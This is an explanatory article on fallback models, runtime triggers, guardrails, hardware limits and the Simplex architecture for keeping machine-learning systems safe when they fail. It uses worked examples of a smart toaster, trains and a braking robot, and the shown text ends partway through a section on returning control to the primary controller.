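# Backup models and hardware protections for machine learning systems that are known to fail

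## What backup models and hardware protections do

Backup models and hardware protections are two ways to keep a product acceptable when the machine learning model inside it fails. Machine learning fits a model to examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that someone wrote. Such a model can be right nearly all the time and still fail in circumstances its builders can describe beforehand, called failure conditions. Examples are darkness for a camera-based obstacle detector and the loss of the main sensor for a forecasting model. A backup model is a simpler, better understood or less capable component that takes over from the learned model, called the primary model, when a failure condition holds. A hardware protection, or hardware limit, is a physical device or property that bounds what the system can do regardless of what the software commands. Both ideas come from older safety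 engineering.

### The layers in a smart toaster

Geoff Hulten, who wrote *Building Intelligent Systems* (2018), imagined a toaster that uses sensors and a learned model to decide how long to toast each slice. Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University retells the example in *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of his textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025). Even a very accurate model will sooner or later pick a time that burns the bread or starts a fire. Kästner accepts that the toaster may burn some toast, but it must never burn down the kitchen. He suggests three mechanisms outside the model that could ensure this.

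The simplest protection is a few lines of ordinary code that cap the toasting time. The cap needs a maximum and a working clock, but no information about the bread. A limit long enough for a thick frozen slice is also long enough to char a thin dry one, and two full cycles back to back can make the toaster hotter than one cycle would. Because the cap is software, heating continues past the limit if the program hangs with the heater on or if the relay that switches the heater sticks shut.

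A separate component with its own temperature sensor can stop the toasting once the reading passes a threshold. It responds to heat instead of minutes, so it can stop the second cycle that the cap allows. It needs an accurate sensor in the right place and a switch that still works. It adds no protection if it shares the stuck relay with the main controller.

The last layer is a thermal fuse, a cheap part that cuts the power when it overheats. It works without a program or sensor reading, but it must sit in the heater's supply line, close enough to the heat. It will not keep the toast from burning, and it may open too late if a crumb catches fire at the element before the fuse has warmed up.

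Kästner's toaster has no backup model, but one is easy to add. Suppose the learned model judges browning from the images of a small camera. If grease on the lens spoils the images, a simple test of brightness and contrast could detect this and switch the toaster to the fixed times of an ordinary dial. The toast would be mediocre, but the toaster would still work. This test is called the trigger. It runs during operation and decides whether a failure condition holds and the backup should take over.

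### The model as an unreliable component

Kästner's chapter *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component that may get any prediction wrong. More training data would improve the toaster's model, but Kästner advises against expecting such improvements to make the other layers unnecessary.

Models fail partly because they learn correlations in their training data, including accidental ones. An image classifier may label a dog in the snow as a wolf because wolves and snow often appeared together in training images. Models may also apply what they learned to inputs that require additional rules. A train's obstacle detector trained only on adult pedestrians can miss a child or a unicyclist, which are out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data).

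These mistakes are systematic, which matters for the design of protections. Kästner contrasts them with the failure of a steel axle. Whether one axle breaks is largely independent of whether another does, so engineers can estimate a failure rate and add a spare. Software fails every time it receives an input that exposes its fault. Most trained models likewise return the same output for the same input, including when it is wrong. Language models are a partial exception because they usually pick their words with some randomness. Asking again can therefore expose some of their mistakes, but not those that *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls "self-consistent". The researchers drew fifteen more random answers to each question a model had got wrong, and counted the error as self-consistent when all fifteen repeated the original wrong answer in meaning.

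High average accuracy can hide a model's consistent failure on one group. Kästner gives the example of a train whose obstacle detector is 99.99 percent accurate on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. If one image in ten thousand shows a wheelchair user, a detector that misses all of them and gets everything else right scores 99.99 percent. A passenger in a wheelchair faces a much higher risk than the average error rate of one in ten thousand, because the detector misses them every time.

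The wheelchair case is a teaching example, but measured results point the same way. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared how often pedestrian detectors missed people when particular body parts were out of view. At one threshold setting, the mean gap in miss rate was 21.1% for hidden ankles, knees and hips, and 4.7% for hidden eyes, ears and noses. People standing behind a parked car are a typical case of hidden lower joints. There is less evidence on wheelchair users themselves, partly because most public datasets of road scenes label everyone on foot or in a wheelchair as "pedestrian". A score for that class cannot show how well a detector does on the few who use mobility aids. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of more than 28,000 images, was built to fill this gap and has nine categories for people using such aids.

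In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies committee considers it essentially impossible for statistical learning alone to match the reliability of established safety engineering. An error rate of 5 percent is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while critical subsystems in safety engineering can have failure rates below one in a billion. These rates differ by a factor of more than fifty million, though the comparison is loose because one measures wrong labels on a benchmark and the other measures failures of working equipment.

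### Two entries on a list of guardrails

If the model will not become reliable enough, the protection has to sit elsewhere in the system. A guardrail is a limit outside the model that keeps its wrong outputs from causing harm. Kästner and Vasilescu (2025), in *Planning for Mistakes*, a lecture from their Carnegie Mellon course that shares its title with the textbook chapter, list five kinds:

- processing the model's predictions further before acting on them
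- cutting predictions off at a limit known to be safe
- fixing particular values by hand, whatever the model predicts
- backup models for known problematic conditions
- hardware protections

The toaster's time cap belongs to the second kind and its thermal fuse to the fifth. Industry uses similar measures, often without a name for them. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021) report in *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* that practitioners monitor inputs, enforce business rules on outputs, run several specialised models and keep simple default outputs for when problems arise. They add that the general role of these patterns is largely unrecognised, which they attribute to the field's immaturity.

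The lecture's claim that guardrails keep operation safe despite wrong predictions "without having to detect mistakes" is plainly true of a thermal fuse but needs qualifying for a backup model. The toaster's brightness test does not detect whether the model's toasting time was wrong, but it must detect the condition in which mistakes are likely. If it fails to, the backup is not used. Kästner's textbook chapter discusses the same case, dark or blurry camera images that call for a backup, under the detection of mistakes rather than under guardrails, which seems more accurate.

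Triggers fail in two ways. In a false alarm, the backup takes over although the primary model was fit to use, and the user gets a worse result. In a missed detection, a failure condition holds but the trigger does not activate, so the primary model stays in use. Making the trigger more sensitive usually reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms.

A hardware limit avoids this trade-off because it acts on the physical result. The fuse opens at the same temperature whether the heat came from a bad prediction, a software crash, a stuck relay or a user who toasted the same slice three times, so its designer did not have to foresee the cause. Kästner's train example includes several such protections. A fenced track keeps most obstacles away from the train, platform screen doors keep passengers off the rails, and pressure sensors in the train's doors stop them from trapping a passenger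 the vision model missed.

Although a hardware limit works whatever the cause of a failure, it can only bound a physical quantity such as heat, pressure, speed or the position of a door. Kästner's other running example is an email program that suggests replies. A fuse cannot stop it from suggesting an offensive one, and his guardrail there is a list of banned words. A physical limit also has to allow normal use. The toaster's fuse must tolerate every temperature that proper toasting requires, and bread burns well within that range. The fuse therefore protects the kitchen, even in many conditions that nobody anticipated, but keeping the toast edible depends on the backup, which covers the conditions that somebody thought of.

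### Reliability and safety

A fuse makes a toaster safer but no more accurate, and this distinction applies throughout this subject. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, defines reliability and safety separately in *Engineering a Safer World*. Reliability is the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant that produces its chemicals on schedule while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe.

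Her best-known illustration is a pressure tank. Strengthening the tank makes it more reliable because it lasts longer on average before it bursts, but when it does burst, the pressure inside will be higher and the damage may be worse. Kästner's chapter *Safety* adds to the example a valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high. A tank with thinner walls and a valve can be safer than a thick-walled tank without one, even though its walls are less reliable.

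Kästner groups most work on model accuracy with measures that make mistakes rarer but don't limit the harm when one occurs. Work on robustness, the property that small changes in the input leave the prediction unchanged, belongs in the same group. Both kinds of work are worthwhile, but a model that errs half as often can still cause a kitchen fire if an error is severe enough and there is no safeguard to contain it.

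Protections can also contribute to accidents. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. When a signal reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and held the controls where they were. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the cooling flow had only begun to increase, so it stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

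No component failed in this accident. The rule to freeze the controls was itself a fallback, but a poor one, because leaving the controls unchanged is safe only at some stages of a chemical reaction. The valve presumably protected the vessel, as a hardware limit should, but it did so by releasing the contents outside, which would not have been safe for people downwind.

### Stopping and continuing

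A fallback can put a system into a safe state, where it can remain without causing harm, or into reduced operation, where it keeps working but more slowly or less well. Cutting the power to a toaster's heater gives a safe state, because a cold toaster does no harm, while falling back to the dial times is reduced operation. If Kästner's train loses its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, it can continue on its cameras at lower speed, with more distance to possible obstacles.

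Which of the two is right depends on the machine. A nuclear plant can use shutdown as one of its main protections, as Leveson points out, but the crew of an aircraft in flight cannot always switch a system off. Even a single machine may have no one state that is always safe. Automated train doors must stay closed unless the train is properly stopped at a platform, but in an emergency evacuation they must open anywhere. A mechanism that only kept the doors closed would trap passengers in a fire.

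Engineers often describe systems as fail-safe, fail-degraded or fail-operational, which roughly means that they respond to a fault by going to a safe state, continuing with reduced performance, or continuing as before. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that publications on automated driving widely use these terms without defining them, and that the existing definitions are partly ambiguous. Kästner's chapter, for example, gives "fail-safe" as another name for graceful degradation, which means continuing at reduced performance. This ambiguity matters in a specification because a supplier who promises a fail-safe controller may be promising a car that stops in its lane or one that continues at reduced performance to the next exit.

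### Why a second copy is not a backup

Spares work well for keeping a system running after a hardware fault. If one of the train's two door cameras breaks, the train switches to the other. A second copy of the toaster's model on a second chip would protect against a dead chip. It would not help with a loaf that the model misjudges, because both copies would choose the same wrong time.

Training a second model separately helps less than one might expect, because models that learn from the same data tend to pick up the same false correlations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one of the test collections, random choice would give agreement one time in three. Two related models from Meta agreed 97 percent of the time, and agreement was generally higher between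 models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 percent.

A backup therefore has to differ from the primary model in whatever the failure condition affects. If a greasy lens causes the failure, the backup must not depend on images from that lens, however different its software is. The toaster's dial meets this requirement because it doesn't use images.

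## Identifying and detecting the conditions in which a model fails

The smart toaster can fall back to its dial only if its designers know that grease on the lens spoils the model's estimates and the toaster can detect the grease while bread is in the slot. Designers find most failure conditions before release, by studying test data and the system's design. The trigger must then check every input for those conditions for as long as the product runs.

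### How designers find failure conditions

The most direct method is to divide the test data into groups and compute the error rate of each. For example, a test set of 10,000 images might include 200 dark ones. If the model gets 60 of the dark images and 98 of the others wrong, its overall error rate is only 1.58%, but its error rate is 30% on the dark images and 1% on the rest. The data can be grouped by anything it records, such as the time of day, the type of sensor or the kind of person in view. Small groups give only rough estimates. With 60 errors in 200 images, the true error rate probably lies between 24% and 37%, but with 6 errors in 20 images, the range widens to about 15% to 52%.

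Measuring failures by attribute works only if somebody recorded the attribute, so datasets that label everyone "pedestrian" hide failures on wheelchair users. Where labels are missing, designers can compare the inputs on which the model failed with its training data. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) made this comparison for a model that predicts a processor's speed from eight hardware counters. On all eight counters, the inputs on which the model failed had a different distribution from the training data. But no single counter was enough to identify those inputs, so a limit on one reading would have been a poor trigger for a backup model or other protection.

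Test data also contains only what somebody thought to collect. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an older safety engineering method, starts from the parts of the system. A team lists each component and the ways it can fail. For each failure, it writes down the effects on the whole system, the possible causes, how the system could detect it and what should happen next, usually with a severity score. For the toaster, one entry might say that a greasy camera lens makes the toasting time far too long, and that the system should detect this by low contrast and use the dial times. Kästner points out that "wrong prediction" is often too broad an entry. A suggested email reply can be off topic, misspelled, impolite, gender-biased or slow to compute, and each of these may need a different remedy.

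Teams that run out of ideas can use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which pairs each component or signal with guidewords such as NO, LESS, LATE and REVERSE. For the toaster's camera image, LESS could mean a dim picture and LATE could mean a picture of the previous slice. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a harm to its possible causes. In Kästner's train example, a door traps a passenger if the vision model misses the person and the pressure sensor also fails. Poor lighting near the door could cause the model to miss the person, so it goes on the list of failure conditions. None of these methods guarantees a complete list.

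Incident records add failure conditions that the team did not imagine. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites a recall by the robotaxi company Waymo, which a US regulator disclosed in December 2025, over a software issue that could make the cars pass stopped school buses. A stopped school bus is easy to describe, so engineers can test for it once it is on their list. But this knowledge comes from failures in traffic. Records of near misses reveal the same conditions with less harm.

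Finally, designers can write down the conditions the system is meant for. In work on autonomous vehicles, this statement is called the operational design domain, and it sets bounds such as the heaviest rain or the highest wind speed in which the system may run. Anything outside the bounds counts as a failure condition, whether or not anyone has seen the model fail there. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic sign detector to show why the statement is not enough. For a car built for Europe, the bounds exclude a Chinese sign, but the model may also fail on signs within the bounds. It may not have learned a rare European sign because the training set had too few pictures of it, or another sign, despite enough pictures, because of how its developers tuned it. Error rates by group might reveal these last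 two failures, provided the test set contains the signs.

### Three kinds of trigger

A direct test measures the circumstances themselves, as when the toaster checks brightness and contrast or a wind gauge grounds a drone. Such tests need few resources, engineers can check them without the model, and anyone can see afterwards why the trigger fired. Their weakness is that they measure a proxy for whether the model will fail. A loaf of dark rye may lower the brightness of a sharp image and make the toaster fall back on its dial unnecessarily. Direct tests can also miss failures, as with the processor model above, which fails on combinations of readings that each look normal.

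A second option is to use the model's own scores. Most classifiers return a confidence score with each answer, and a low score can serve as a trigger. The scores need checking first, because a model can give a wrong answer a high score. Calibration adjusts the scores so that, for instance, answers scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. This holds only on average and for data similar to the calibration data.

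Developers can also measure how unfamiliar an input is by checking how much the members of an ensemble disagree about it. An ensemble is several copies of a model trained from different random starting points. The copies tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data, because they were all trained to fit it, and to disagree on other inputs, where training didn't constrain their outputs.

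Out-of-distribution detectors measure unfamiliarity more directly. A common one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which describes an input by a list of features x and compares it with the mean μ of the training data:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. Dividing by it allows an unusual combination of features to give a large distance even when every feature is within its normal range. Separate limits on each feature would miss these combinations. Other detectors use the distance to the nearest training examples, or train a network to compress and rebuild its inputs and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model from separate ones wrapped around it. A built-in detector saves computation, but its quality depends on the model it monitors.

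Health checks detect only whether the parts are working. They catch a late answer, a missing reading, or a server that does not respond. If the toaster's model has not returned a time within two seconds of the bread going down, ordinary code can start toasting for the time set on the dial. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) includes a time limit for a whole task, after which its monitor declares that the robot has failed. A health check cannot detect a wrong answer that arrives on time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a run in which an AI agent misses its goal without an error or a crash. It separates runs in which the agent stops while the goal is still achievable from runs in which some step has made the goal impossible. A backup could still finish the job only in the first case.

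Some fields use their own triggers, such as tests of whether a moving machine can still reach safety, or classifiers that screen requests to a language model.

Designers often combine triggers. Sharma (2026), in *AI-Driven, Timing-Aware Power Optimization*, proposes a chip-design tool that returns to a fixed procedure if the ensemble disagrees strongly, if a feature lies outside the calibrated range, or if a calibration check fails, but the proposal has no results from a trained model yet. The usual difficulty with acting on any single trigger is that false alarms add up. Two triggers that each fire on 3% of good inputs can together fire on up to 6%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* addresses this by dividing detection between two monitors. In a box-closing task, one monitor detected 99% of erratic movements, so the other was most useful there if it didn't add false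 alarms.

### When handing over pays

A high chance of error in the primary model is not enough reason to switch. The backup may be just as bad on the same input, and switching has costs of its own, such as computing time, a delay or an annoyed user. The rule that accounts for this is to use the backup on an input x when

L_primary(x) > L_backup(x) + c

L is the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible mistake's probability times the harm it does, and c is the loss from switching.

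The reject option is an older version of this rule, in which a fixed loss for declining to answer, d, replaces the backup's loss and the switching cost. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces confidence-based rejection to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. In the simplest case of Chow's rule, a mistake has a loss of 1, and the classifier declines whenever the probability of its best answer is below 1 − d. If d is 0.1, the classifier answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

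A fixed rejection threshold is reasonable when every rejected case goes to a person who charges the same fee each time and is nearly always right. It is less reasonable when the backup performs poorly on some inputs. If the primary and the backup both err on 30% of foggy images, Chow's rule with d = 0.1 would still send those images to the backup, for no benefit.

Later work on learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues framed in 2018, also accounts for the performance of the expert, who may be a person or another model. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) gives a typical cost of deferring as α + β if the expert is wrong and β if the expert is right, where β is a fixed fee. With α = 1, the expected cost is the expert's chance of error plus the fee, which is the right-hand side of the rule above. *A Query Is Not a Commitment*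 (2026) similarly states that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives a new method of training the deferral decision and proves it equivalent to Chow's rule with a deferral cost.

Nobody knows the losses from using the primary and the backup on a single input, so designers have to estimate them from groups of similar inputs or train a model to do so. The data collected once the system is running is also lopsided. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* distinguishes full information, where the loss of every available action becomes known, from the case where only the chosen action's loss does. In the second case, a false alarm goes undetected because the backup answered and nobody learned that the primary would have been right. Running the primary in the background on a sample of the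 inputs sent to the backup would fill this gap, as long as the correct answers eventually become known.

### A worked example

The dark images from the start of this section make a convenient example. The failure condition covers 2% of inputs. The primary model errs on 30% of these and on 1% of the rest, and the backup errs on 5% everywhere. All errors are equally costly and switching is free. For 10,000 inputs, the errors are:

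| Arrangement | Errors on the 200 dark inputs | Errors on the other 9,800 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 60 | 98 | 1.58% |
| Backup with perfect detection | 10 | 98 | 1.08% |
| Backup with 90% of dark inputs caught, 3% of the others flagged | 15 | 110 | 1.25% |
| Backup with 90% caught, 11.5% of the others flagged | 15 | 143 | 1.58% |
| Backup for everything | 10 | 490 | 5.00% |

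The trigger in the third row achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement, but most of its alarms are false. It hands over 180 dark images correctly and 294 other images needlessly, because the other images outnumber the dark ones 49 to 1.

The backup breaks even when it prevents as many errors as it adds. Handing a dark image to the backup lowers the chance of error by 25 percentage points, so catching 90% of dark images prevents 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.0045 errors per input. Each false alarm raises the chance of error by 4 percentage points, so flagging a fraction f of the good inputs adds 0.98 × 0.04 × f = 0.0392f errors per input. The two are equal at f = 0.0045 / 0.0392, or about 11.5%. Above that fraction, the system would make fewer errors without the backup.

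Both simplifying assumptions affect the result. If each switch is a hundredth as harmful as an error, the break-even point falls from 11.5% to 8.8%. But if an error in the dark does ten times as much harm as an error in daylight, no rate of false alarms would make this trigger worse than having no backup, and even using the backup for everything would do less harm than using the primary alone. This is one reason an obstacle detector should have a far more sensitive trigger than a film recommender, even if their error rates are identical.

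### Setting a threshold on a simulated power grid

The trigger produces a score, and someone has to choose the level at which it fires. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, examines this choice for a simulated local electricity network with 907 nodes. The primary controller, which sets generators, batteries and other equipment, is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, meaning it learned by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The backup is a conventional optimiser that searches for the cheapest settings within the network's limits, one period at a time.

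The trigger is the disagreement of an ensemble. Each member predicts a whole distribution of future rewards for the agent's chosen action, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, produces further variants. This yields B predictions P₁ to P_B. The score is their average squared distance from a central distribution P*:

EU = (1/B) Σ W₂(P_b, P*)²

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance. For distributions of a single number, its square is the average squared difference between matching percentiles of the two distributions. The score excludes the spread within each prediction by design, because that spread reflects the randomness of weather and demand, which further training would not remove. Disagreement between predictions, however, suggests that the agent has had too little experience of such a state.

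To set the threshold, Zhang compared the agent with a reference policy in situations that were in neither the training data nor the final test. He kept the critical states, those in which the agent fell short of the reference by more than three times the acceptable margin, and computed the disagreement score in each. He then placed the threshold so that the share of critical states scoring below it equaled the rate of missed detections he chose to tolerate.

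With a tolerance of 10%, the system handed 75.8% of the test episodes to the optimiser. This removed 94.0% of the critical constraint-cost gap, which is the agent's extra penalty for unsafe voltages and overloaded lines compared with the reference. With a tolerance of 20%, it handed over 61.5% of the episodes and removed 88.0% of the gap.

The trigger's results are good, but less dramatic than 94.0% sounds, because handing over 75.8% of episodes at random would remove roughly 76% of the gap. At the looser threshold, the trigger removed 88.0% of the gap, compared with about 62% for random handovers. The stricter threshold removed 6 percentage points more of the gap but handed over 14 percentage points more of the episodes. If the backup handles most episodes, the learned agent may not be worth having in such conditions. The method limits missed detections on the calibration states but not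 false alarms. It was tested only in simulation, where a reference policy is available for comparison, so operators of a real network would have to find critical states some other way.

Zhang's comparison with other detectors is perhaps more useful than the headline figures. One test measured the chance that a random unfamiliar episode scores higher than a random familiar one. An ensemble of eleven reached 0.986, and four standard detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, reached between 0.967 and 0.977, so the choice of detector hardly mattered on this test. Another test measured whether higher scores went with larger losses of reward, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The ensemble scored 0.61 and the standard detectors between −0.22 and −0.16. The standard detectors could identify unusual episodes but not the ones in which the agent would do badly, which is the information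 the decision rule needs.

Zhang found that the raw scores of separately trained ensembles are not comparable, so he calibrated a threshold for each. A team that retrains its primary model has to set the threshold again.

### Models that choose the fallback themselves

In Zhang's system, ordinary code compares a number with a threshold. Other software leaves the decision to a model by adding "other" or "defer" to a list of options. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably four small open models, each with about 4 billion parameters, pick that option when they should. The models route requests by choosing from a fixed list.

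The test presents each input with fifteen regular options and one fallback. In one version, the input's category is among the regular options. In the other, a different category replaces it, so the fallback is the right answer. Each version has two equivalent wordings. One lists the categories the fallback covers, and the other says it covers whatever the regular options don't. A model passes on an input if it gets all four resulting requests right.

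Across the four models and three datasets of questions and customer requests, the pass rate ranged from 18.2% to 81.0%. The worst result came from Intern-Decision, which often failed to choose the fallback, the option for anything the others don't cover, even when it understood the question. In a separate test, it correctly classified 329 of the 500 questions in one dataset. On those 329, it chose correctly 97.9% of the time when the question had its own option, but only 23.1% of the time when the right answer was the fallback. Another model, JevK5, had the same problem even when it was told the correct category. It made no mistakes with regular options, but it chose the fallback in only 71.1% of the cases that required it with one wording and 14.8% with the other.

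One part of the study tested the decision rule itself. Xie and colleagues gave the models estimates of the quality of a fast answer and a slow one, an extra cost for the slow one and a weight λ for that cost. The correct choice was to defer if

q_slow − λc > q_fast

Each question had two values of λ, one that required deferring and one that did not. No model chose correctly for both values on any question. In one case, the fast answer had quality 0.80, the slow answer had quality 0.95, and the weighted cost of deferring was 0.10. Deferring was therefore better, scoring 0.85 (0.95 − 0.10) against 0.80, but the model Kev chose the fast answer. When given the two totals already calculated, Kev and JevK5 chose correctly every time.

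One approach is to have the model do only the part it is good at and leave the rest to code. Xie and colleagues had Intern-Decision name the category, then used a table to look up the right option. This method answered 65.8% of the questions correctly in both versions, compared with 21.0% when the model chose directly under the exclusion wording. The remaining errors occurred because the model named the wrong category, which the table cannot correct.

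Adjusting the threshold raised the share of required fallbacks that Intern-Decision chose from 22.6% to 75.6%, but it also raised false fallbacks from 1.4% to 20.6%. In the example with dark images, a false-alarm rate of 20.6% would be well above the break-even rate.

The threshold can also be set to limit false alarms instead of missed detections. The researchers sorted the scores of n inputs that did not need the fallback and put the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. With 99 inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below α on average if new inputs resemble those used for calibration. When the researchers applied thresholds from one dataset to another, the rate exceeded the limit in 19 of 48 comparisons and reached 17.4% in the worst case. Even where the limit held, the models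 could fail most of the four-request tests, because a trigger can meet the limit by rarely firing at all.

The study used small models and artificial assignments, so its percentages are weak evidence about larger models or real services. It does show that including a fallback option in the list is no evidence that the model will use it. Kev was almost perfect in a simpler version with banking requests, so a developer would have to test a model to find out whether it uses the fallback.

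### What triggers miss

A direct test cannot detect a condition that nobody listed. Out-of-distribution detectors partly cover this gap, but Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers for treating "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing. A model may handle an unfamiliar scene well, in which case the detector's alarm is false.

A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can also miss inputs on which the model fails, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. For example, a European road sign that the model failed to learn still looks familiar to the detector if the training data included pictures of it. The detector may also miss a new object whose texture and shape resemble something in the training data. Ensembles have a related weakness, because copies of a model trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer.

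A model can fail when the same inputs come to need different answers, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. If a toaster that sets its time from images of bread gets a new owner who likes darker toast, the images look as they did before, so no test of them will reveal that the toasting times are now wrong.

Attackers can exploit the gap by making changes too small to look unusual. Zhang's results are mildly encouraging, because the ensemble's disagreement generally rose as simulated attacks on the sensor readings grew stronger. But the optimiser would not help much if it received the same falsified readings.

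Some errors that all input tests miss are easier to detect by their effects. Kästner describes a train in which a learned model sets the speed and a separate controller brakes if a gyro sensor shows the train leaning dangerously in a curve. The controller can do this without identifying why the speed was wrong, but it can act only once the train is leaning, and there must still be enough time for the brakes to work.

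## Switching from a learned controller to a simpler one

The Simplex architecture, designed by Lui Sha and colleagues, is a way to keep a protection like Kästner's train controller from acting too late. A simpler controller takes over before the machine can reach a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe. The trigger depends only on where the next action could take the machine, so it doesn't have to recognise darkness, grease or any other failure condition.

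### How the Simplex architecture works

A Simplex system has a primary controller, a backup controller and a decision module that chooses between them. The primary can be a neural network that nobody has verified. Engineers verify the other two parts before the system runs. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe a cycle that repeats at every time step:

1. The primary reads the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and proposes an action.
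2. The decision module works out where this action could take the machine by the next step.
3. If the backup could keep the machine safe from there, the machine carries out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise the decision module discards the proposal and the backup acts instead.

A state is recoverable if the backup could take over in it and keep the machine out of every unsafe state from then on. In symbols, let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the machine takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the backup's action. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

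s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R

Once the backup takes over in R, it therefore keeps the machine in R. A machine that starts in R can be proved safe, because the decision module allows the primary's action only if it leads to another state in R, and the backup's action always does. The proof assumes nothing about the primary, which could be badly trained or choose its actions at random.

A system can be unharmed so far but already past recovery, so being recoverable is the stricter requirement. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. Physical systems usually have this kind of inertia. A toaster's element stays hot for a while after the power goes off, so a controller that must keep the bread below some temperature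 has to cut the power before the bread reaches it.

Papers use different names for the same parts. The primary is called the advanced, complex or neural controller, the backup is called the baseline, safety or recovery controller, and the trigger is called the forward switching condition. *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, by Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. A decision module has to calculate when to intervene, which an instructor judges from experience.

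### A stopping-distance example

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its primary can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², its backup brakes at 2 m/s², and the decision module checks the gap every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the robot accelerates until the next check. It then covers 2 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.205 m and reaches 2.1 m/s. From that speed, the backup needs 2.1² / (2 × 2) = 1.10 m to stop. The backup must therefore take over when the gap falls below about 1.31 m. For speed v, time between checks T, acceleration a and braking b, the general formula is

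d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

At a gap of 1.35 m, the primary may continue even if it is accelerating the robot straight at the wall, because the robot will still have 1.145 m left at the next check. If checks were slowed to one every half second, the backup would have to take over at 2.69 m, about twice as far from the wall.

The threshold of 1.31 m assumes the worst possible proposal. A decision module that checks the actual proposal can often wait longer before switching. If the primary proposes to coast, the robot will cover 0.2 m and then need 1.0 m to stop, so the primary can keep control down to 1.2 m. Phan and colleagues list both methods: shrinking the recoverable region by the most that the state can change in one step, or having the decision module simulate the proposed action. If the outcome of an action is uncertain, the module can compute all the states the machine might reach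 and check that every one is recoverable.

All of this depends on the assumed braking rate. On a wet floor the backup may brake at only 1 m/s², and a decision module still set for 2 m/s² will hand over too late. The table shows the worst case, in which the backup takes over with 1.10 m left at 2.1 m/s.

| Actual braking | Threshold the robot needed | Speed at the wall with a 1.31 m threshold |
|---|---|---|
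| 2.0 m/s² | 1.31 m | 0 |
| 1.8 m/s² | 1.43 m | 0.66 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.68 m | 1.05 m/s |
| 1.0 m/s² | 2.41 m | 1.48 m/s |

Small errors in the assumptions about braking can matter a lot. If the brakes are 10% weaker than assumed, they remove only 90% of the robot's kinetic energy, so it is still moving at almost a third of its original speed at the point where it should have stopped. If the brakes also take 0.2 seconds to engage, a robot moving at 2.1 m/s travels another 0.42 m before it starts to slow down.

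Designers can plan for the weakest braking they consider possible and set the threshold at 2.41 m. The robot is then safe on a wet floor, but on a dry one the backup intervenes more than a metre too early, which amounts to a false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues recommend this general approach, in which designers model a range of disturbances and require safety across all of it. They also warn that a safety guarantee is invalid if the real system differs significantly from its model. Using a range does not remove this problem, because designers still have to decide how slippery a floor can get.

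### Returning control without rapid switching

In the original Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the primary controller stays off after a switch until someone manually re-enables it. This is reasonable if the primary is broken, but if it made one bad proposal in an otherwise good run, leaving it off wastes its better performance.

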